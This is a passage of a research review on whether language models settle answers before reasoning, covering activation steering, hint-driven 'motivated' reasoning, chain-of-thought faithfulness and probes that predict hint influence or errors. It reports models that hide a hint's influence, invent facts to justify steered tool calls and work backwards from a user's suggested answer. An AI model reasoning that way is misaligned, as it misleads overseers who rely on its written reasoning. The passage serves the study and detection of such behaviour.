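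One way to remove the late push is to steer only the reasoning and stop before the answer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) compares this with steering everything, using tasks that involve risky choices and steering towards emotions such as fear. In several tasks, the two had broadly the same effect, which suggests that much of the influence came through the reasoning. However, this was an initial comparison at one fairly high steering strength, and a direction for fear may behave differently from a direction for an answer.

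Unlike steering, patching uses activations that the model produced itself. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) patched activations between two versions of a prompt. Patching at the question and at certain filler tokens reproduced 16.2% of the effect of changing the prompt in a Gemma 4 model and 19.3% in a DeepSeek model, well above the results of patching random tokens. Most of the effect remains unexplained, so the model's own activations at a few positions may have much less influence than strong steering suggests.

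### Deleting the reasoning and rewriting it

Cox and colleagues also ran two tests that changed the text instead of the activations. For each model and task, they used 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model go straight to its answer. In the other, GPT-5 made small edits to the model's own reasoning, such as adding a negation, so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table shows how often the answer changed, from the least affected model to the most.

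| Task | Reasoning deleted | Reasoning edited to imply the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Deleting the reasoning usually made little difference, so the models could reach most of these answers without it. On the anachronism task, a probe could read the answers almost perfectly in advance and the models barely needed the reasoning to reach them, yet contrary reasoning overturned them more often than on any other task. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as held "defeasibly", meaning that it is present from the start but can be overturned. A readable early answer is therefore poor evidence that the written reasoning won't change the final one.

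A low AUC doesn't necessarily mean that a model needs its reasoning. Qwen 2.5 3B had an AUC of only 0.690 on logical deduction, but deleting its reasoning changed none of its 50 answers. The model may already have had those answers at the colon in a form that a difference of averages can't detect, or it may have worked them out in the few tokens between the colon and the answer. The deletion test used only questions that the model had answered correctly, which were probably the easier ones.

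### Models trained to reason

The five models above can write out reasoning when asked, but they were not specially trained to deliberate at length. Cox and colleagues repeated the experiments on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The AUC exceeded 0.9 only on the anachronisms task, and even there, steering flipped hardly more answers than random vectors did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes the final answer depend more on the written reasoning and less on any early answer.

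The model's architecture may be the cause instead. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many alternative MLPs. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) left the same model out of their steering experiments because they thought such models need a different steering technique. They successfully steered two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B.

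Their experiments concern a model's decision to call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Before the first reasoning token, a linear probe predicted this decision with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks (When2Call and BFCL). Ke and colleagues found much weaker early detection of needless calls in Qwen3-4B with thinking turned on, but the two probes predicted different things. Many benchmark prompts make the right decision obvious, because a tool plainly fits the request or plainly doesn't. It's harder to predict the rare occasions when a model will call a tool by mistake.

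To steer, Esakkiraja and colleagues subtracted the average pre-answer state before a reply without a tool from the average before a tool call. They added this vector to make the model call a tool, or subtracted it to prevent a call, on 100 new examples in each direction. Unlike Cox and colleagues, they steered while the model read the prompt as well as while it wrote. The abstract gives flip rates of 7% to 79%, depending on the model and benchmark. These are the rates at the strongest setting:

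| Model and benchmark | Calls prevented, thinking on | Calls prevented, thinking off | Calls induced, thinking on | Calls induced, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 18% | 62% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | – | 21% | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | – | 79% | – |

As a control, the researchers steered with a true-versus-false vector from an unrelated logic task, and this flipped no decisions. This is a better control than a random vector because the model presumably uses that direction for something. However, they describe applying the vector during generation, so they may not have applied it to the prompt.

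Steering flipped Qwen3-4B more often with thinking on than with thinking off in every comparison. If the vector acted only on the final decision, reasoning beforehand shouldn't make the model easier to steer, so the reasoning seems to have amplified the vector's effect. This may be because steering acts on many more tokens when the model reasons, but even then the effect builds up through the reasoning.

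### Reasons for a decision the model was pushed into

In one example, a user asks to hear "Baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it also wrote in its reasoning that the tool didn't match the request, but added that the user might want the volume tool and that it should therefore set the volume to 100.

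Esakkiraja and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare steered and unsteered responses and sort the differences into six categories. The two judges agreed on 161 cases in which steering caused the model to call a tool. In 108 of these, the model invented facts, parameter values or user intentions to support the call. In another 48, it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it for weak reasons, as in the "Baby Shark" example. The researchers describe this as rationalization.

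The task probably inflates those numbers. A model that declines to call a tool often does so because information is missing or no tool fits. If steering makes it call one anyway, it has to invent the missing value or stretch the tool's purpose, and either counts as rationalizing. Preventing a call requires no invention, and only 4 of the 88 such flips on which the judges agreed involved invented support. More often the model hedged or wavered. Asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model questioned whether it needed the state as well as the city, wrote nearly three times as much as before, and then asked for more details.

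Many decisions stayed the same under steering. For a question about the weather in Quintana Roo, steering made the reasoning more than three times as long and filled it with doubts about whether the tool accepts states, but the model still made the same call. Even without steering, the model had reasoned for longer, usually much longer, on the examples where its decision flipped. These cases were probably less clear-cut, with a weaker early decision.

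### When it is reasonable to explain afterwards

Post-hoc reasoning isn't necessarily a fault. Cox's blog post compares the model to an excellent maths student who knows the answer to an exam problem on sight and writes out the derivation because the exam requires it. The derivation may be valid, and the student may still rely on it for the final answer. Cox and colleagues also argue that a model gains little from working everything out again if it is already confident. If it makes a mistake partway through the reasoning, returning to its first answer may be better than following the mistake to its conclusion.

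In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) could predict at the first token of the reasoning whether four open-weight reasoning models would refuse a request, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.95. They likewise don't treat this as a failure in itself, since some requests are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. They are more critical of the reasoning that follows. Once they fixed the first 20% of it, different continuations nearly always led to the same decision. This shows that the later reasoning rarely changes the decision, though the first 20% may have helped to determine it.

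Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that on problems a model can't solve without reasoning, its answer usually settles only partway through the text. Reasoning may affect the answer even when it leaves out something else that influenced it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports that reasoning that never mentions a planted hint can still carry part of the hint's effect.

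Apparent confabulation could also be honest reasoning from corrupted beliefs, if steering changes what the model takes to be true about Messi. The blog post argues that this is unlikely, because making an implausible sentence plausible requires false premises that match each other, and random corruption would rarely produce them. But the post's examples don't seem to require much coordination. In all three, the model names the athlete's sport correctly and then asserts that the action is common in that sport. A general push towards affirming that things fit together would be enough to produce all three, without any plan to defend a chosen answer.

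Whether post-hoc reasoning is harmless depends largely on whether the model drops a wrong early answer when its explanation fails to support it.

### A wrong early answer without steering

Steering creates wrong early answers artificially. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) looked for one that occurs naturally. In its test question, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 attempts. Turning on thinking hardly helped, although 9 of the 10 correct answers came with it on. In one response, the model compared walking speed, weather and effort, and briefly mentioned where the car might be parked without resolving the question.

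This could be an early answer that the reasoning failed to correct, or a new mistake made during the reasoning, because a distance of 100 metres suggests walking whenever the model considers it. To look for an early answer, Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle reported "walk" in 10 of the 16 attempts that ended in "walk" (63%), compared with 17% on unrelated prompts. At the start of the response, it reported "walk" in only 6 of the 16 (38%).

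The oracle also output "walk" for 5 of the 6 attempts it examined that ended in "drive". Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late. But the oracle read activations from just before the model recommended driving, when any override should already have happened. It may have been detecting the influence of the short distance, which is present in every attempt, rather than the model's decision.

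## Spotting hint-driven reasoning before and after it is written

Jo's car-wash question always mentions the 100 metres, so the experiment can't show how much that detail affected the answer. Researchers can measure an influence more directly by adding it themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that one option is correct, and see whether the answer changes.

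### The paired-prompt test

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, use this test to give each hinted run one of three labels. Suppose the model picks A when there is no hint:

| Hinted option | Answer with the hint | Label |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | Motivated |
| B | A | Resistant |
| A | A | Aligned |

Occasionally the model switches to an option that the hint didn't suggest, and those runs get no label. A resistant run is easy to recognise because the answer differs from the hint. Motivated and aligned runs can look the same, since in both the model picks the hinted option and gives reasons for it. Telling them apart requires the model's answer from the unhinted run.

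*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) used pairs like these. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the study added cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written explanations didn't mention them. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) added six kinds of hint to MMLU and GPQA questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

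### How often newer models acknowledge a hint

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Hints added as text changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was lowest for hints presented as the model's own earlier answer (35.5%) or a professor's opinion (53.9%), and highest for a stolen answer key (79.4%).

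DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the judge may have been more lenient. The judging method clearly affects the score. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three models. For the professor hint, the main judge gave 53.9% and the second method gave 97.3%. Apparently the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often went on to argue as if they had reached the answer independently.

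People who see only the final response are much less likely to see the hint mentioned. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned it, compared with 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, though a short final response may omit the hint simply because it leaves out most of the reasoning.

### Training probes on the unacknowledged cases

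Mirtaheri and Belkin tried to detect a hint's influence from activations when the text doesn't reveal it. They used Qwen3-8B with thinking turned on, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The questions came from MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and AQuA (algebra word problems). For every option of every question, they made a prompt with each of three hints:

- a sentence attributing the answer to an expert
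- an XML tag marking the correct choice
- a prefilled reply, so that the model appears to have already given the answer

The prefilled reply changed the most answers and the XML tag changed the fewest. Models followed the hint most often on CommonsenseQA and least often on AQuA, where they could check an option by doing the algebra.

For the expert and XML hints, the researchers dropped any run whose reasoning contained "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They didn't filter the runs with prefilled replies, so the reasoning in some of those may openly mention the earlier answer.

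They recorded the pre-answer state and then the state at the last token of the reasoning, before the final answer. The main results use the last layer, and detection generally improved in deeper layers.

Their probe is called a Recursive Feature Machine. Unlike a linear probe, it compares a new activation vector $x$ with all the training vectors $x_i$:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sqrt{(x-x_i)^\top M (x-x_i)}\Big).$$

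The square root is a distance, and $L$ sets how quickly a training example loses influence as it gets further away. If $L = 10$, an example at distance 5 has a similarity of 0.61, and one at distance 30 has 0.05. The fitted weights $\alpha_i$ determine whether each example raises or lowers the score. The matrix $M$ determines how much each direction counts towards the distance. After fitting the probe, the method finds the directions that change the score most, gives them more weight in $M$, and fits again, for ten rounds. This probe usually worked better than a linear one, especially before the reasoning, although linear probes did better on Llama at the end of the reasoning.

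For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, the hinted prompt, the full reasoning and the final answer. They told it which option the hint favoured and asked whether the answer would probably have been different without the hint.

| Runs the detector had to separate | Before the reasoning | At the end of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated from all others | Probe AUC of 0.65–0.82 | Not needed, since the answer reveals resistance |
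| Motivated from aligned | Probe about equal to GPT-5-nano | Probe better than GPT-5-nano |

The probe's advantage at the end was clear in Qwen and Gemma but smaller in Llama. An earlier study of Qwen2.5-7B, *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models*, also found that probes could predict early in the reasoning whether the model would follow a hint.

A probe that can match a reader of the whole argument is impressive, but the comparison favours the probe in two ways. The probe learned from thousands of labelled runs on the same benchmark with the same hint, whereas GPT-5-nano had only a description of the task. The second row also includes only runs that ended in the hinted option. Nobody can know which runs those will be before the reasoning starts, so a developer who wanted an early warning would face the task in the first row.

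### One question through both probes

In one example, Qwen3-8B answers A to an ARC-Challenge question. The researchers then add an XML tag marking B as correct.

Before Qwen writes anything, the pre-generation probe compares the activations at the end of the hinted prompt with those from earlier prompts. A high score predicts a motivated run. To predict correctly on all kinds of runs, the probe must detect both that the model would have answered differently without the hint and that it will follow the hint.

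Qwen's reasoning then supports B without mentioning the tag, and its answer is B. This rules out a resistant run, which makes the post-generation probe's task easier. The probe compares the activations at the last reasoning token with those from earlier motivated and aligned runs, and gives a score of 0.954. GPT-5-nano, given the same reasoning, wrongly classifies the answer as uninfluenced by the tag. The probe's score comes from a regression, so it isn't a 95.4% probability that the run was motivated.

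Mirtaheri and Belkin could confirm that the probe was right only because they also asked the question without the tag. A developer who knows about a hint can do the same, so they don't need a probe. The probe would be more useful for influences that are unknown or hard to remove, but the researchers haven't yet tested it on those.

### Following the hinted option through the reasoning

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had favoured. For Qwen on MMLU with the expert hint, probe accuracy at layer 20 was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, fell in the middle to near the 0.25 expected from guessing, and rose to 0.95 at the end. They suggest that the model "reengages" with the hinted option as it approaches its answer.

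High accuracy at the start is expected, because the model has just read the hint. The model still has access to the hint when accuracy dips, because the hint stays in the key-value cache. But a token in the middle of the reasoning may be part of a sentence about photosynthesis, for example, and its activations may contain little about the hint because the model doesn't need it to choose the next word.

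Accuracy rises at the end partly because the hinted option is also the answer in motivated and aligned runs, so a probe that detects the coming answer will identify the hint. But accuracy was also high when the final answer didn't follow the hint, so Qwen's activations seem to represent the hinted option even when it chooses another. Finding the hinted option in the activations therefore doesn't show that it influenced the answer. A model that considered the hint and rejected it could produce the same U-shape.

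At the end of each sentence of reasoning, the probes in *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) estimate the log ratio of the probability of the correct answer to that of the user's wrong suggestion. Unlike the identity of the hinted option, this ratio tracks how strongly the model leans towards the suggestion. It doesn't show how much of that lean the suggestion caused, because the model may have favoured the wrong answer anyway.

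### What the probe might be detecting

A run counts as motivated if the hint disagrees with the model's unhinted answer and the model follows the hint. It counts as aligned if the hint and the unhinted answer agree. Among runs that end in the hinted option, the labels differ only in whether the hint conflicted with the answer the model would have given without it. A probe could therefore separate them perfectly by comparing the hint with the model's own leaning, without detecting anything about how the model justified its answer. Boppana and colleagues found that this leaning is often readable early for MMLU questions.

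Conflict could also explain much of the 0.65–0.82 result. Take 100 questions with four options each and one prompt hinting at each option. About 100 of the 400 prompts will agree with the model's own answer and 300 will conflict with it. Suppose the model gives in to half of the conflicting hints, which makes 150 motivated and 150 resistant runs. A probe that detected only conflict would rank every motivated run above the 100 aligned ones but tie with the 150 resistant ones, so its AUC would be

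$$\frac{100 + 0.5 \times 150}{250} = 0.70.$$

A probe with no information about whether the model was going to give in could still have an AUC of 0.67 if the model gave in to a third of the conflicting hints, or 0.81 if it gave in to 80% of them.

Low initial confidence is another possible explanation. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that a hint changes the answer only if its push is at least as large as the model's lead:

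$$\log \frac{p(\text{own answer})}{p(\text{hinted option})} \le \text{push},$$

where the probabilities are those without the hint. If the model gives its own answer 60% and the hinted option 20%, the lead is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, and a push of 1.5 is enough to change the answer. If it gives them 90% and 2%, the lead is about 3.8 and the same push fails. Yao and colleagues measured this in models that answer with a single letter, but Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, found something similar in three small reasoning models. They sampled hundreds of responses to each prompt, with and without a hint. On average, a hint raised the log-odds of the suggested option by about the same amount whether its initial probability was low or high, at least between 10% and 90%. This held for hints attributed to a professor, a friend and even the user's dog, although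 the professor had a larger effect.

A probe that detected only how unsure the model was could therefore predict many of the changes. A probe might also detect how easily a question can be swayed. Guo and colleagues found large differences between questions, and the questions that moved most for the dog also tended to move most for the friend, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89. Any of these signals could be useful to a developer who only wants a warning, but none of them is evidence of rationalization.

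Some changes of answer may not be due to the hint. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) took problems that Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen 2.5 7B had got wrong, hinted at the correct answer, and kept the runs that switched to it without mentioning the hint. When they asked these questions once more without the hint, the models solved 59% of them. Mirtaheri and Belkin always took the most probable token, so the answers don't vary between samples. But any change to the prompt might change the answer when two options are almost equally probable. One hint for each question also pointed to the correct answer, which the model might have reached by better reasoning.

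### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most useful control is to compare motivated and resistant runs on questions where the model had the same initial lead. The hint conflicts with the model's answer in both kinds of run, and the model started out equally confident, so a probe can't use either fact to tell them apart. Researchers could estimate the lead by sampling the unhinted question many times, as Guo and colleagues did, and group questions by lead, as Yao and colleagues did. If the pre-generation probe still works within a group, it must be detecting something else, such as how strongly the hint influences the model.

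Yao and colleagues also include the sentence "One of the listed options is B," which names an option other than the model's own answer but gives no reason to choose it. A probe that flags these prompts as often as prompts with real hints is probably detecting the mismatch between the named option and the model's answer.

Angdembay and colleagues tried a different approach. They removed the hint from the text before recording activations at the end of the response, so their probe couldn't compare the hint with the model's leaning. (The activations are therefore not quite the ones the model had while writing.) They compared hint-induced changes with problems the model had solved unaided:

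| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B AUROC | Qwen 2.5 7B AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the full response | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| Probe on the question alone | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Classifier trained on the text | 0.611 | 0.751 |

The question alone reveals a good deal about whether a run was hinted, because all the hinted runs came from problems the model had failed at first. Llama's probe transferred weakly to a separate set of responses that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful. Among those with wrong answers, its AUROC averaged 0.616 across layers, compared with 0.413 for a probe trained on the questions alone. This suggests that Llama's probe detected more than how hard the problem was. Qwen's probe didn't transfer from these maths problems.

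A probe that passed all these controls might still be detecting that the hint persuaded the model, rather than that the model invented an argument for it. A hint can lead a model to consider an option it had overlooked and find good reasons to choose it. To identify rationalization, researchers also need to know where the steps of the argument came from.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

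In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They built a partial copy of the model from about 30 million features, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept such as the number 5. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features contribute to other features and to the next token.

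They asked the model for a calculation that involved finding $\cos(23423)$ and multiplying it by 5. The model can't work out that cosine in its head. The user claimed to have done the calculation by hand and got 4. In the graph, the model's value for the cosine came from the user's answer: features for 4 and for dividing by 5 led to features for 0.8. The model then wrote a value beginning with 0.8 and multiplied it by 5, as if the calculation had confirmed the user's result. (With the angle in radians, the cosine is actually about 0.755.)

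The researchers tested this by suppressing the original model's features for 4, 5 or division by 5, which moved the response away from 0.8. They also changed the answer the user suggested, and the reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. When they changed the suggested answer for $\sqrt{0.64}$, which the model can calculate, its response sometimes included doubts about its own work but always reached the correct result.

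This is much stronger evidence of rationalization than a high probe score, because the researchers could see the model derive a step of the argument from its conclusion and could disrupt that process. Cox and colleagues had to steer their models towards an early answer to produce false premises, whereas here an ordinary sentence from the user was enough. But this is one artificial example, which the researchers chose with a clear guess about what they would find. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it couldn't explain why the model paid attention to the user's answer.

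Changing the suggested answer is much easier than drawing an attribution graph, and could give probes better labels. Researchers could vary the suggestion on many arithmetic problems and label a run as rationalized only if its intermediate values change to fit the suggestion. A probe trained on those labels would have to distinguish runs where the model worked backwards from runs where it only changed its answer.

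## Predicting correctness before the answer

An answer can be readable from a model's pre-answer state and still be wrong. If a probe could predict the mistake from the same state, a developer could look up the answer, pass the question to a stronger model or have the model decline, instead of letting it answer wrongly.

### P(IK) and an early query-only probe

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had Anthropic models give 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. They then trained the models to output, at the last token of the question, the probability that they knew the answer, called P(IK) for "I know". If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the ideal output was about 0.67.

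The table gives AUROCs for the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. The four training tasks in the last column are those in the first four rows.

| Test task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| LAMBADA (filling in a missing word) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

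After training only on trivia, the model ranked arithmetic questions surprisingly well by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but the probabilities it gave on new tasks were usually too low. Its Brier score on arithmetic was therefore 0.194, compared with 0.042 after training on arithmetic as well.

P(IK) doesn't quite measure the model's ordinary pre-answer state, because Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network along with the new output. That training may have created part of the signal.

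Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, trained a small neural network on Llama 2 7B's activations at the last token of the query, without changing Llama's weights. The network predicted whether the response would be a hallucination with an average accuracy of 84.3% over 15 kinds of task. Accuracy was 96% for converting numbers but about 74% for dialogue. When the researchers asked Llama 2 whether it could answer accurately, it nearly always replied that it could.

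The 84.3% figure is probably somewhat high, because Ji and colleagues scored each response with three automatic measures and labeled it only if all three agreed, which excluded borderline cases. The probe also transferred badly between tasks. It was 65.1% accurate on translation after training on question answering, but only 37.5% accurate, worse than random guessing, when the tasks were swapped.

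### A direction learned from trivia

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single direction could predict correctness across subjects. They recorded the state at the last token of each question in six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Like Cox and colleagues, they used a difference of averages. Their direction $w$ is the average state before a right answer minus the average state before a wrong one. A new state's score is its position along $w$, measured from the midpoint between the two averages, so a positive score means the state is closer to the average for right answers.

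The researchers built the direction from TriviaQA and tested it on five other datasets without retraining. For comparison, they trained a classifier on OpenAI embeddings of the same trivia questions instead of the activations. They also asked each model to state its confidence before answering. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

| Test questions | Direction | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
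|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the text classifier beat the direction in five of the six models, so a trivia question's wording and topic reveal a lot about whether a model will get it right. But the classifier did much worse on new subjects, while the direction mostly held up. This is the study's best evidence that the activations contain something more general than the topic. However, the direction did worse than Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence on arithmetic (0.835 against 0.913), and worse than the text classifier on Olympic medals for Qwen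 2.5 7B.

All three methods failed on GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual recall and arithmetic reasoning may have separate correctness directions. But arithmetic itself can't be the obstacle, because the trivia direction worked well on sums such as 5 plus 2. GSM8K problems take several steps, and the models solved only 11% to 44% of them. Directions built from each dataset's own questions did reasonably well on that dataset, including GSM8K, so the activations seem to contain information about success on these problems that the trivia direction doesn't capture.

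Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. Their states on those questions lay even lower along the direction than on questions they answered incorrectly. The low position is partly due to the method, because the researchers counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they computed $w$, but that doesn't explain why these replies were lower than other wrong answers. The researchers suggest that the direction also represents confidence, and some cases fit this. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's had the highest scores. A. A. Milne's also scored high, but Mistral answered 1892 instead of 1882.

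The direction worked well with only 160 labelled questions, and with 2,560 it worked as well as with the full set of more than 48,000.

### Maths, code and images

Probes do better on maths if they train on maths. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, separately for each model and type of problem. They compared them with two simple baselines, one using only the length of the question and one using the words in it, with more weight on distinctive words (a method called TF-IDF). These are some of the AUROCs:

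| Model and task | Probe | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, maths | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, maths, low reasoning effort | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, maths, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, maths, high effort | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, code | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, code | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

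In the Qwen maths rows, the predicted outcome is whether a single answer is correct. In the GPT-OSS rows, it is whether the majority vote over five answers is correct, and in the code rows, it is whether at least one of five programs works.

On maths, the probe clearly beat both baselines. On code, counting words did nearly as well, and slightly better in the last row. So a probe score of 0.91 can be mistaken for self-knowledge when the task's vocabulary is enough to achieve much of that score.

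More reasoning made success harder to predict. As GPT-OSS 20B went from low to high effort, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0% while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. One would expect this if the outcome depends more on what the model writes while reasoning. A nonlinear probe reached 0.76 at high effort, which suggests that the signal is still there in a form a linear probe can't use. I wouldn't rely on this result, since the same kind of probe reached only 0.67 at medium effort. The paper describes its maths scores as averages over three datasets, and one of them, AIME 2025, has just 30 questions. At high effort the model got 28 of those right, so a third of the average AUROC may depend on two wrong answers.

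Even imperfect probes can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each model in a pool and sent each question to the model with the highest value of $\hat p - \lambda \hat c$, where $\hat p$ is the predicted chance of success, $\hat c$ is the model's typical cost, and $\lambda$ is the weight on cost. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this method matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B at high effort, at about 70% lower cost.

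Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, looked more closely at prompt length. He gave Qwen3-4B 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, and it solved 40.1% of them at the first attempt. A linear probe at the last prompt token predicted which, with an AUROC of 0.881. But prompt length alone scored 0.657, so the probe might have been partly measuring length. To remove this, he fitted a straight line for each of the 2,560 numbers in the state, predicting it from the prompt's length $t$, and kept only what the line couldn't explain:

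$$\tilde h_k = h_k - (a_k + b_k t).$$

Suppose one of these numbers tends to rise by 0.01 for every extra token. For a prompt 200 tokens longer than average, the method subtracts 2 more than it does for a prompt of average length. He fitted the lines on the training tasks only, then applied them to the test tasks. The new probe's AUROC was 0.842, so length explains only a small part of the original result.

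This rules out little beyond a linear effect of length. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and Di Cicco didn't test a baseline that used their difficulty or their words. That kind of baseline did well for Lugoloobi and colleagues on the same benchmark. Di Cicco also limited each program to 1,024 tokens, so some may have failed only because they were cut off. A probe could predict those failures by detecting that a task needs a long solution.

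The approach also works for models that take images. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models on 10,000 questions about pictures. Probes at the last token of the question predicted hallucinations with AUROCs of about 0.90 to 0.93 in seven models and 0.61 in the eighth, FastVLM. The questions came from a mix of six benchmarks, so the probes may have gained some accuracy by recognising which benchmark a question belonged to.

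### Training on the rate of failure

Most of these probes learn from a yes/no label based on a single answer. Suppose a model asked about the hare's nest gives "form" 40% of the time and each of six wrong words 10% of the time. Its most probable answer is correct, so the question gets the label "right", although the model fails in 60% of samples. A question that the model answers correctly 98% of the time gets the same label. The label can also understate the model's accuracy, if the most probable answer is wrong but the remaining probability is spread over several wordings of the right one.

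Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, argue that the target should be the model's rate of failure on the question. They sampled ten answers to each question and used the fraction that were wrong, $\hat y$, as a "soft" target. The probe outputs a risk $\hat p$, and training minimises

$$-\big[\hat y \log \hat p + (1-\hat y)\log(1-\hat p)\big],$$

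which is lowest when $\hat p = \hat y$. The idea is not new, since P(IK) used 30 samples per question in the same way. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. If the true failure rate is 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points.

The researchers used an attention probe, as Boppana and colleagues did, but applied it only to the prompt. They tested five models with up to 9 billion parameters on three question-answering datasets. With soft targets, AUROCs were 0.69 to 0.86 on SQuAD, 0.66 to 0.82 on Natural Questions and 0.59 to 0.75 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Compared with yes/no labels, soft targets improved the AUROC in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset and left it unchanged in the other two. The average gain was about 0.027. Switching from a linear probe to an attention probe usually made a bigger difference, but the linear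 probe used the last layer's activations averaged over the whole prompt, which may be a weak way to use one.

Whether a yes/no label is a poor target depends on how the developer will run the model. If the model always gives its most probable answer, the prompt determines the outcome, and a yes/no label records what the developer wants to predict. A soft target may still help in training by showing which questions were close calls. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that yes/no success is easier to predict than the success rate, but they scored the yes/no predictions with AUROC and the rate predictions with a rank correlation, so the numbers aren't comparable.

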